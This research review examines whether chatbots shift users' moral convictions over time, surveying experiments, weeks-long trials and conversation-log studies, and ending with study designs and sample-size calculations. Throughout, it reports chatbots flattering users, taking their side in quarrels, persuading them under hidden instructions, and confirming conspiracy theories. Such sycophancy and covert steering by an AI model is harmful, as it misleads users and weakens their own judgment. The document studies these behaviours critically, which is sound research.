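Participants also noticed the secret instruction a little. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A default leaning might be harder to notice, because the chatbot's behavior would not change and it would have no particular message to add to its answers.

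Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the service. At ten conversations a week, an average user would discuss it about once every five years. A chatbot has few chances to influence a conviction that its user rarely mentions. Ruth's conviction about meat, by contrast, is relevant most days, because she asks about food and every menu has to include meat or leave it out.

These experiments can't show how years of being offered options by a chatbot would affect a person's moral convictions. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and Shu and colleagues chose events that most people had barely heard of. A closer test would recruit people with strong, long-held moral convictions and have them use chatbots with different default leanings for many months, on a subject that comes up in their daily lives.

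## Experiments with chatbots that agree, including trials lasting weeks

A chatbot can also strengthen people's existing moral convictions by agreeing with them. Suppose Ruth objects to the veal her brother serves at a family lunch, and each later tells a chatbot about it. If the chatbot sides with whoever is talking to it, both may come away surer that they were right and less willing to make peace.

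Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to affirm what users already think or have done. Researchers have found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people surer that they are right, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers compare the chatbot with. Only a few trials have lasted several weeks, and they provide little evidence that the effect grows over time.

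### Who was right in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday conflicts. In two, participants imagined they had posted about a quarrel on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. They then rated how right their behaviour had been, and how far they should apologize, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

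In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the agreeing chatbot than with the disagreeing one, on scales from 1 to 7.

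| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live conversations, the groups differed in how right they felt by the equivalent of 17 points on a 100-point scale. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source changed the effects. As in the experiments on moral advice, participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

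The effect was smaller for people's own quarrels, perhaps because they remembered what had happened and had already formed a view. Even so, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, where judgments could easily shift. Each moral judgment was about a single act. Ruth's brother could decide he had behaved well at lunch without becoming more certain that eating meat is acceptable in general.

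The experiments also can't show how much of the difference came from agreement. One chatbot approved of the user's actions and the other condemned them, and participants gave their ratings only afterwards. The agreeing chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, the disagreeing one may have made them doubt themselves, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

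*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people, in a single conversation about a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that condemnation produced a good part of Cheng's effect, although the two teams asked different questions. In practice, a chatbot's effect depends on what the user would have heard otherwise. The agreeing chatbot may leave Ruth's brother much surer of himself than a blunt friend would have, but it may make little difference if he would otherwise have talked to nobody.

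### More extreme and more certain

Steve Rathje and colleagues studied chatbots that agree with users on political issues that many Americans see in moral terms. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation. Hedrih (2026) describes the four groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group talked with a GPT-4o chatbot told to validate their view, another with a chatbot told to question it, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. The fourth, an active control, talked about owning cats and dogs.

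Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Because the researchers had a control group, they could show that agreement itself had an effect, which Cheng and colleagues could not. But the effect was small, and the chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

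A second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and a third tested whether the effect came from one-sided facts or from validation. When chatbots supplied facts, users' attitudes became more extreme if the chatbot agreed with them than if it disagreed. When chatbots offered only approval or disapproval, the side they took had no detectable effect on how extreme attitudes became, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

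This result makes it harder to separate revision from drift. Suppose a chatbot gives Ruth five accurate facts about slaughterhouses and leaves out every fact that might trouble a vegetarian. If she thinks about the five facts and becomes more certain, she has responded to reasons, but the chatbot selected them. She may not notice the selection, since participants generally saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

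The increase in certainty conflicts with the earlier experiment in which GPT-4 could weaken people's confidence in their political views but not strengthen it. The two teams used different issues and instructions, and an effect of about four points would be easy to miss. Neither team measured moral conviction, so Rathje's participants may have become surer of their views on guns without seeing guns as more of a moral issue.

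### When an agreeable chatbot brings people closer

If sycophancy hardens people's views, those who start out leaning in opposite directions should end up further apart after using a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. Some were moral or social, such as how much money to share with a stranger or contribute to a common pool, while others were neither, such as forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either straight away or after talking with a chatbot.

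The chatbot was sycophantic, making 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who talked with it made decisions 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without it. The researchers found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

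A more sycophantic version of the chatbot did less to bring people closer together, but it still didn't push them apart compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from what the chatbot tells them. Frequent AI users' decisions converged more, which fits this explanation. The researchers looked for but found no signs of another possible explanation, that the ten opposing arguments mattered more than the sixteen supporting ones because people hadn't thought of them.

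The participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. A chatbot can therefore make people more moderate and more confident at the same time. Researchers who measured only confidence could conclude that people had become entrenched, while those who measured only moderation could conclude the opposite.

These results are good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't necessarily push people's views further apart, but the participants had only just encountered the decisions they were considering. A participant who has spent a minute thinking about how to share money can learn something from almost any argument. Ruth has already heard most of the arguments about meat, so the few opposing ones in a mostly supportive reply would probably teach her less.

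### Three weeks of agreement

None of these experiments tested the effects of repeatedly using an agreeable chatbot over several weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one of the few randomized trials of repeated use. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a group that used no chatbot and answered surveys only at the start and end. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 personal topics each time. The topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that automatic approval could do some harm.

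All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned users' reasoning. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with users by default, the researchers ran the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. Among people assigned to a chatbot, 84% completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

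The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one. A positive d means the sycophantic group scored higher on the outcome as worded.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Feeling understood by AI, relative to people | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
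| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |

People in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. This shift appeared early and lasted through the trial, but did not clearly grow. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so this finding needs confirmation more than those on their main outcomes do.

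Intellectual humility, a person's readiness to accept that they might be wrong, did not change. With about 340 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the difference between groups at −0.14 to 0.16. The trial could have missed a small change in either direction, but it would probably have shown if three weeks of agreement had made people markedly more closed-minded.

Participants also reported how certain they were of their perspective after each conversation, and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenging group but not significantly more certain than the neutral one. Together with Cheng's results, this suggests that the absence of challenge affects certainty more than active agreement does. The only measure that rose over time was how understood participants felt by the chatbot,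 which increased in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, but faster in the sycophantic group.

However, the trial was not designed to test whether agreement makes people more certain of a particular conviction. Participants talked about various personal problems, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Someone who discussed a friendship on Monday and her sleep on Wednesday had little opportunity to become more certain about either. Ruth, by contrast, complains about the same brother and the same veal every week, perhaps to a chatbot that remembers the last complaint. The researchers also did not ask about moral convictions, so the lack of change in humility doesn't show that such convictions would stay the same.

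### Other trials lasting weeks

Most other trials of repeated chatbot use have focused on wellbeing and relationships. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a month of conversations with an AI that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. They also randomized whether the conversations were emotional or political. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points in the moment, but this benefit shrank with repeated use. After a month, it made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

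*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial of Replika, a companion chatbot, with a control group that did not use AI. This trial too concerned social health and relationships. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) followed two groups of users for several weeks, and one became more comfortable than the other with seeking personal help from AI. This resembles the shift in advice-seeking that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

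Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study of ChatGPT by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, and a UK AI Security Institute study that found people often followed an AI's personal advice but were no happier for it. They say both are consistent with their own finding that the type of chatbot did not affect people's wellbeing. Wellbeing is a poor measure of moral views, because someone can come to judge her brother much more harshly without any change in how happy she feels.

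The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues measured a political attitude repeatedly, but its chatbot argued against users' views on basic income instead of agreeing with them. The chatbot's passing remarks had about the same small effect on people with strong views as on people near the middle of the scale. The trial defined strong views by their distance from the midpoint, not by moral conviction. All the participants used a chatbot throughout, so the trial also can't show whether eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use changes people's views on its own.

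### Losing other people's objections

Chatbots that agree may affect moral views most by changing whom people talk to. When Ruth complains about her brother to a friend, the friend may ask whether her brother knew how strongly she felt, or remind her that she served cheese made with calf rennet at Christmas. Such objections can show her a mistake or the limits of her principle. If she complains to a chatbot that simply agrees, she doesn't hear them. Over a year, her view could harden even if the chatbot gives her no new arguments for it.

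Some evidence supports the first part of this account. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). The three-week trial found the shift towards asking AI for advice, and its sycophantic chatbot also gave more self-focused advice. In Cheng's experiments, the agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

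The remaining steps are inferred, because none of these trials showed that people heard fewer moral objections from others or that their moral views hardened as a result. Participants in the three-week trial spent no less time with other people, and may have argued with them as much as before. Many friends are also agreeable. If most of Ruth's friends are vegetarians, even a rather sycophantic chatbot might give her more arguments against her view than they do.

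How much agreement people hear also depends on which chatbots they keep using. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People seem to like agreement up to a point, and Ruth might soon stop using a chatbot that praised everything she said.

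Less pushback wouldn't always worsen a person's moral views, either. In the torture experiment, most students became less opposed to torture when a group of strangers disagreed with them. A student who had talked to an agreeable chatbot beforehand might have kept a conviction she had good reason to hold.

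## Records of how people use chatbots for moral questions

In an experiment, researchers decide what people discuss with a chatbot and often how the chatbot behaves. Surveys and stored conversations can show how often people ask chatbots moral questions outside experiments, and how the chatbots answer. They show much less about whether anyone's moral views change as a result.

### How many people ask

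Many people go to chatbots for personal advice. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 people in the United States, 25% had used AI for advice on a personal matter, the same share as for recipes or cooking. Another 19% would consider it, and 50% would not. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). About a quarter used chatbots daily, and one in ten used them for emotional support.

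These questions cover more than moral advice, since a personal matter could be something like a haircut. To learn mainly who seeks moral advice from chatbots, Zheng, Law and colleagues, in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 Americans in two samples how often they did so, from never to at least once a day. People who prayed and attended services more often also consulted chatbots more often (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33), mostly because they sought moral advice more often in general, even excluding religious sources. Many people who ask a chatbot for moral advice therefore probably also ask friends and relatives, who may give different advice.

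Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations sought a perspective on what to do next. This is compatible with YouGov's 25%, which is the share of people who have ever asked, not the share of conversations. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The relationships category would include a conversation in which Ruth complained to Claude about her brother's veal.

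### How Claude responds to people's values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values in Claude's conversations. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and list the values in them. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide a reply. The most common values were helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%), which are closer to standards of good service than to moral values such as benevolence.

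The Claude models also classified how Claude had treated the user's values. The last column leaves out the 36% of conversations that contained no values to respond to.

| Claude's response | Share of all 308,210 | Share where the user expressed values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
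| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported people's values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. It resisted strongly mostly when people tried to get harmful or unethical material, so it would rarely have openly opposed someone with an ordinary moral view.

Huang and colleagues also looked for mirroring, in which Claude expresses the same value as the user. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations where Claude was supportive, 15.3% of those where it reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. The researchers leave open whether mirroring is sensible responsiveness or sycophancy, and their method doesn't record who raised a value first.

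Claude reframed people's values most often in conversations about mental health and relationships, acknowledging the person's concern and suggesting another way of looking at it. Relationship advice was especially likely to feature "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". If Ruth got such advice about the veal, it would be about how siblings should treat each other and might not mention calves. The study did not measure whether such advice affected users. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

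### Asking a chatbot who is right

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which people left moral questions to a chatbot. They considered these conversations to have the potential for value judgment distortion, in which a person makes judgments that are not true to their own values. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters talks to an AI about a plan to clear it and, without noticing, comes under pressure to put economic needs first.

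The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe, following instructions to consider how often the user sought moral verdicts, how much was at stake, how confident the AI sounded and whether the user pushed back. The table gives an example of each level from these instructions, with the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

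| Level | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop replying to someone after three dates, and the AI firmly says yes | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Over eight messages about a sister's wedding, a user asks whether they were wrong or selfish and should feel guilty | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | A user seeks verdicts on divorce, parenting, career, politics and money, and trusts the AI's judgment above their own | About 1 in 2,100 |

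About 1 in 190 conversations, 7,883 in total, were moderate or severe. If these were spread evenly among users, a person who has ten conversations a week would have two or three of them a year. They probably aren't spread evenly, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not tell how many came from the same people.

The rate of severe cases is especially uncertain. Opus and a human rater each rated 50 conversations on seven scales. They chose the same level 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But severe cases are ten times rarer than moderate ones, so even a few one-level errors could distort their rate. If Opus had wrongly rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the conversations it rated severe.

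The instructions also exclude conversations in which the AI only agrees with a judgment the user already holds. If Ruth calls her brother callous and Claude agrees, the conversation doesn't count, but it may count if she asks what to make of him and Claude calls him callous. The rates therefore leave out much of the kind of agreement that, in experiments, made people more certain they were right. They also leave out a year of menus that treat chicken as ordinary food, because Ruth never asks whether eating chicken is wrong.

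Sharma and colleagues found potential for distortion most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of these showed moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% for society and culture, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development. These figures combine value judgments, false beliefs and delegated actions. People who sought moral verdicts mostly asked about partners, relatives and colleagues, or about their own conduct. Claude often answered with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". These are moral judgments about particular people and acts, and only a few of the published examples come close to a general conviction like Ruth's.

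In nearly all of these conversations, people asked for Claude's verdict, and they rarely disputed it. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people gave up their judgment voluntarily, without Claude pushing them. The high rate of asking is partly built into the measure, though, since a conversation scores highly when the user keeps asking.

Two of the study's four authors, including the lead author, worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company also supplied the conversations and the models that rated them, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the ratings. However, the findings are not flattering to Claude, and the researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

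### Why potential is not change

Suppose Ruth asks Claude whether she was wrong to walk out of the family lunch. Claude says she was, and she replies, "You're right." She may have thought so already, she may have changed her mind temporarily, or she may just want to end the conversation. The transcript would be the same in each case, because it doesn't record what she believed beforehand or a week later. To find out whether conversations like this change people's views, researchers would need to link them to surveys of the same people.

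Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some accepted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. In another 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), users acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and then expressed regret with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

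The researchers found no such cases for value judgments. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since they could detect a case only if the person recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had drifted would probably not notice. The researchers also had no confirmed example of these cases to test their classifier on.

### The rise in 2025 and users' approval

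Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so to study change over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it.

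Part of the rise came from people discussing riskier topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more comfortable talking about private troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Users may also have had less reason to complain about other things. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, and 50 of them (5%) show potential for distortion. If better models lead to 400 fewer complaints about faulty code, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600, even though nobody relies on Claude's judgment more than before. The researchers could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

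Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, including those where they asked for moral verdicts. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, training a chatbot to win approval might make it more likely to give moral verdicts.

The researchers tested this possibility with a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They wrote 360 conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgment, then had the preference model choose from up to 32 replies to each. Its choices did not substantially change the share of replies that took over the user's judgment.

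### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

If millions of people consult the same few chatbots, their views could become more alike even if no single conversation looks worrying. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could be self-reinforcing, because models learn popular views from people and repeat them to users, and later models learn from what those users write.

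They illustrate this with a mathematical model in which people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person combines their own observations with a chatbot's summary of everyone's estimates, without realizing that the summary already includes their own. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the chatbot passes the error on to everyone else. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each user's view, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. The group settles confidently on a wrong answer if

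n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, values slightly above 0.1 for both weights are enough, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But the model assumes that the question has a true answer and that users never talk to one another, so it is not a forecast of what will happen to moral views.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this process in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They used a language model to identify the concepts in people's messages, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. Messages about veal, slaughterhouses and animal rights would score low, and adding some about prayer and taxation would raise the score.

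The diversity of these value-related concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three version updates the researchers could test. They also followed the heaviest 1% of users individually and found that the diversity of concepts was lower after updates, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07).

Gradual changes in who uses chatbots can't easily explain a sudden turn on the day of an update, but the chatbot may not have changed anyone's ideas either. If a new version is better at some tasks or refuses more requests, people may immediately start asking it different things. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and say they don't yet know why diversity dropped.

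The diversity score also reflects which subjects people raise, not which side they take. A thousand users could all start asking about abortion, which would lower the score, and still disagree about it as much as before.

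## What long-term drift would look like and how to detect it

None of the studies so far followed people's moral convictions through a year of ordinary chatbot use. Researchers who want to do so must first decide what to look for, because value drift could take several forms, and some would leave people's stated positions unchanged.

### Five patterns in the data

Suppose 1,000 people rate how wrong it is to eat meat, from 0 to 100. Their ratings average 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and half fall on each side of the midpoint. They also rate their certainty from 0 to 100, answer the moral conviction items from 1 to 5, and say whom they consult on moral questions. For the next year, they use a chatbot that treats meat as ordinary food. The invented figures below show how five kinds of drift might look at the end of that year.

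| | Average rating | Standard deviation | Certainty | Moral conviction | Moral questions taken to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 20 | 60 | 3.5 | 1 in 10 |
| Movement towards the chatbot's leaning | 44 | 20 | 60 | 3.5 | 1 in 10 |
| Users becoming more alike | 50 | 16 | 60 | 3.5 | 1 in 10 |
| Entrenchment | 50 | 24 | 70 | 3.5 | 1 in 10 |
| De-moralization | 50 | 20 | 60 | 3.0 | 1 in 10 |
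| Handing questions over | 50 | 20 | 60 | 3.5 | 4 in 10 |

A fall in the average suggests movement towards the chatbot's default leaning only if researchers have measured that leaning. They should measure it in the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chatbot apps with the interfaces that programmers use to reach the same models. ChatGPT-5.3 showed sycophancy on moral questions 45% of the time in the app and 20% through the programmers' interface, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed it 43% of the time in the app and 82% through the interface. Even with the right measurement, the average could fall for a reason unrelated to chatbots. If a popular television series about small farms made meat more acceptable to everyone, ratings would also fall among people who had never used a chatbot.

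Users becoming more alike and users moving in the same direction are separate changes, and either can happen without the other. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured both. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice on three real dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about their general values after each one. Most participants discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything or promote any values. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

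People who had talked with a chatbot put more weight on personal interests such as success than the readers did (d = 0.37 to 0.51). This difference had nearly vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's rankings of their values showed no sign of having become more alike, although by then people differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. A news event could also make people more alike. For example, a slaughterhouse scandal might shock people who had never thought about meat, while vegetarians would learn nothing new, and this would narrow the gap between them.

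Entrenchment is easy to miss in an average because the two sides move in opposite directions. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) suggests how it could happen without anyone noticing. The paper offers a theory, not an experiment, in which a user's questions become narrower as the chatbot adapts to them, and the user grows more confident without learning anything new. A fierce public campaign for a tax on meat could also push the two sides apart, so that pattern alone would not show that chatbots were the cause.

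De-moralization appears as lower scores on the conviction items while the person's position stays the same. Ordinary habit can cause this. After seven years without meat, Ruth may shop and cook as she always does and rarely think about why she avoids it, so she might describe her diet in less moral terms even if she had never used a chatbot.

People can start handing moral questions over to a chatbot, which changes how they reach moral judgments, before any of those judgments change. Two trials suggest that how people seek help can change within days or weeks. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Those whose chatbot adapted to them, using past conversations or an initial survey, differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people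 talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, found that the emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Neither trial focused on moral questions. Outside a trial, someone might also turn to a chatbot more often because a close friend had moved away.

These patterns can also offset one another in group statistics. If the chatbot made half its users more moderate and the other half more extreme, the standard deviation might not change. Researchers therefore need each person's record as well as the group's figures.

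### Designs from weakest to strongest

The cheapest design is a single survey that compares chatbot users with non-users. It could find a difference worth investigating, but it would rule out almost no other explanations for that difference, because the two groups probably differed before chatbots existed. For instance, Americans who often consult chatbots about moral questions also pray more often. If they were also more opposed to abortion, religion would be a more obvious explanation than chatbot use.

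A panel compares people with their own earlier answers, which rules out anything that stays the same, such as their upbringing, as the explanation for a change. Organizations that already run panels could add the conviction items and a few questions about chatbot use at little cost. They would need at least three rounds to separate lasting change from noise, and a comparison group of people who rarely use chatbots to show how much views change anyway. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, note that more schemes now let people donate their anonymized chats, so researchers needn't rely on what participants remember asking. But a panel can't rule out events that change both chatbot use and moral views. For example, someone who has a baby may start asking a chatbot for advice and, for separate reasons, change their mind about eating meat.

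A model update offers a better comparison, because it changes a chatbot for all its users at about the same time. Researchers could check whether those users' views began to move in a new direction over the following months while the views of people using other chatbots did not. That would rule out slow causes such as ageing, and any national event that affected both groups equally. Other changes in the same update, such as a longer memory or a friendlier tone, could still explain the shift.

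The researchers would also have to start surveying people before the update. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched public reviews of Character AI, a social chatbot app, to the version available when each review appeared. It did not track individual users, and the people who review one version may be quite different from those who review the next.

Another difficulty is that a chatbot can change without a new name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5 through its API, one from August 2025 and one from October. In August, undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy outweighed desirable ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams collected the two sets of conversations, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, researchers who rely on release dates could miss an important change. Asking the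 chatbot the same moral questions every week would show when its leaning moved. Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits of this kind to detect secret attempts at persuasion.

A developer could improve on this design by giving the update to a random half of its users three months early, which would make the comparison an experiment.

Outside researchers can't usually control updates, but a university with a research grant could randomly encourage some people to use a chatbot. It might offer half of a panel a free subscription, then compare everyone who got the offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't. Because the offers are random, religion or personality can't explain a difference between the groups. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment of this type during the 2024 US elections. It used paid quizzes to encourage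 participants, and the researchers held back $5 of each prize until the winner completed the next survey, which gave people a reason to stay in the study.

The encouragement must affect people's views only by changing their chatbot use, so a quiz about animal welfare would be a bad way to encourage use in a study of Ruth's convictions. The result also applies only to people who respond to the offer. That excludes someone who already talks with a chatbot for two hours a day, though her views may be the most exposed to drift.

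The strongest design randomly assigns people to chatbots that differ only in their default leaning and keeps them there for months. Because everyone uses a chatbot, a difference between the groups can't be explained by chatbot use itself or by who chooses to use one. Adding a group without a chatbot would show the effect of use itself. Developers could run such a trial most easily, but Velez and colleagues showed with their eight-week trial that a university can do it too. They built their own service and let participants bring over a summary of their preferences from their previous chatbot to make switching easy. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison.

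Recruitment was harder. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters and got 3,160 participants, about one for every 1,600 invitations. People who accept such an invitation may be unusually curious or relaxed about AI.

Even this design can underestimate drift. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that one person's changed views and standards of evidence can spread to family and friends who don't use AI. If Ruth's chatbot makes her more relaxed about meat and she then cooks for a friend in the comparison group, both may change, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Recruiting people who don't know one another would reduce this problem. Participants may also keep using their old chatbot on their phones, which would shrink the difference too.

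### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a researcher expects a year with a slanted chatbot to shift convictions by d = 0.1. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 24 points, that is 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, about three times the effect of the passing remarks about basic income. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

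n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.1, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570.

Measuring people's views beforehand reduces this number considerably, because much of the variation in the final ratings was already there. If the earlier and final ratings have a correlation of r, the researcher can multiply n by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, that gives 1,570 × 0.36, or about 565.

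Encouraging people to change their chatbot use, rather than controlling it directly, increases the sample needed. If the encouragement changes use for only 30% of people, and the chatbot shifts those people by d = 0.1, the average difference between the groups is only 0.03. The sample must then grow by a factor of 1 / 0.3², or about 11, from 565 to about 6,300.

| Study | People per group |
|---|---|
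| Random assignment, no earlier measure | 1,570 |
| Random assignment with an earlier measure (r = 0.8) | 565 |
| With an earlier measure, if 19% drop out | 700 |
| With an earlier measure, to detect a difference of 0.1 between the effects on people with strong and weak convictions | 2,260 |
| Encouragement that changes use for 30%, with an earlier measure | 6,300 |

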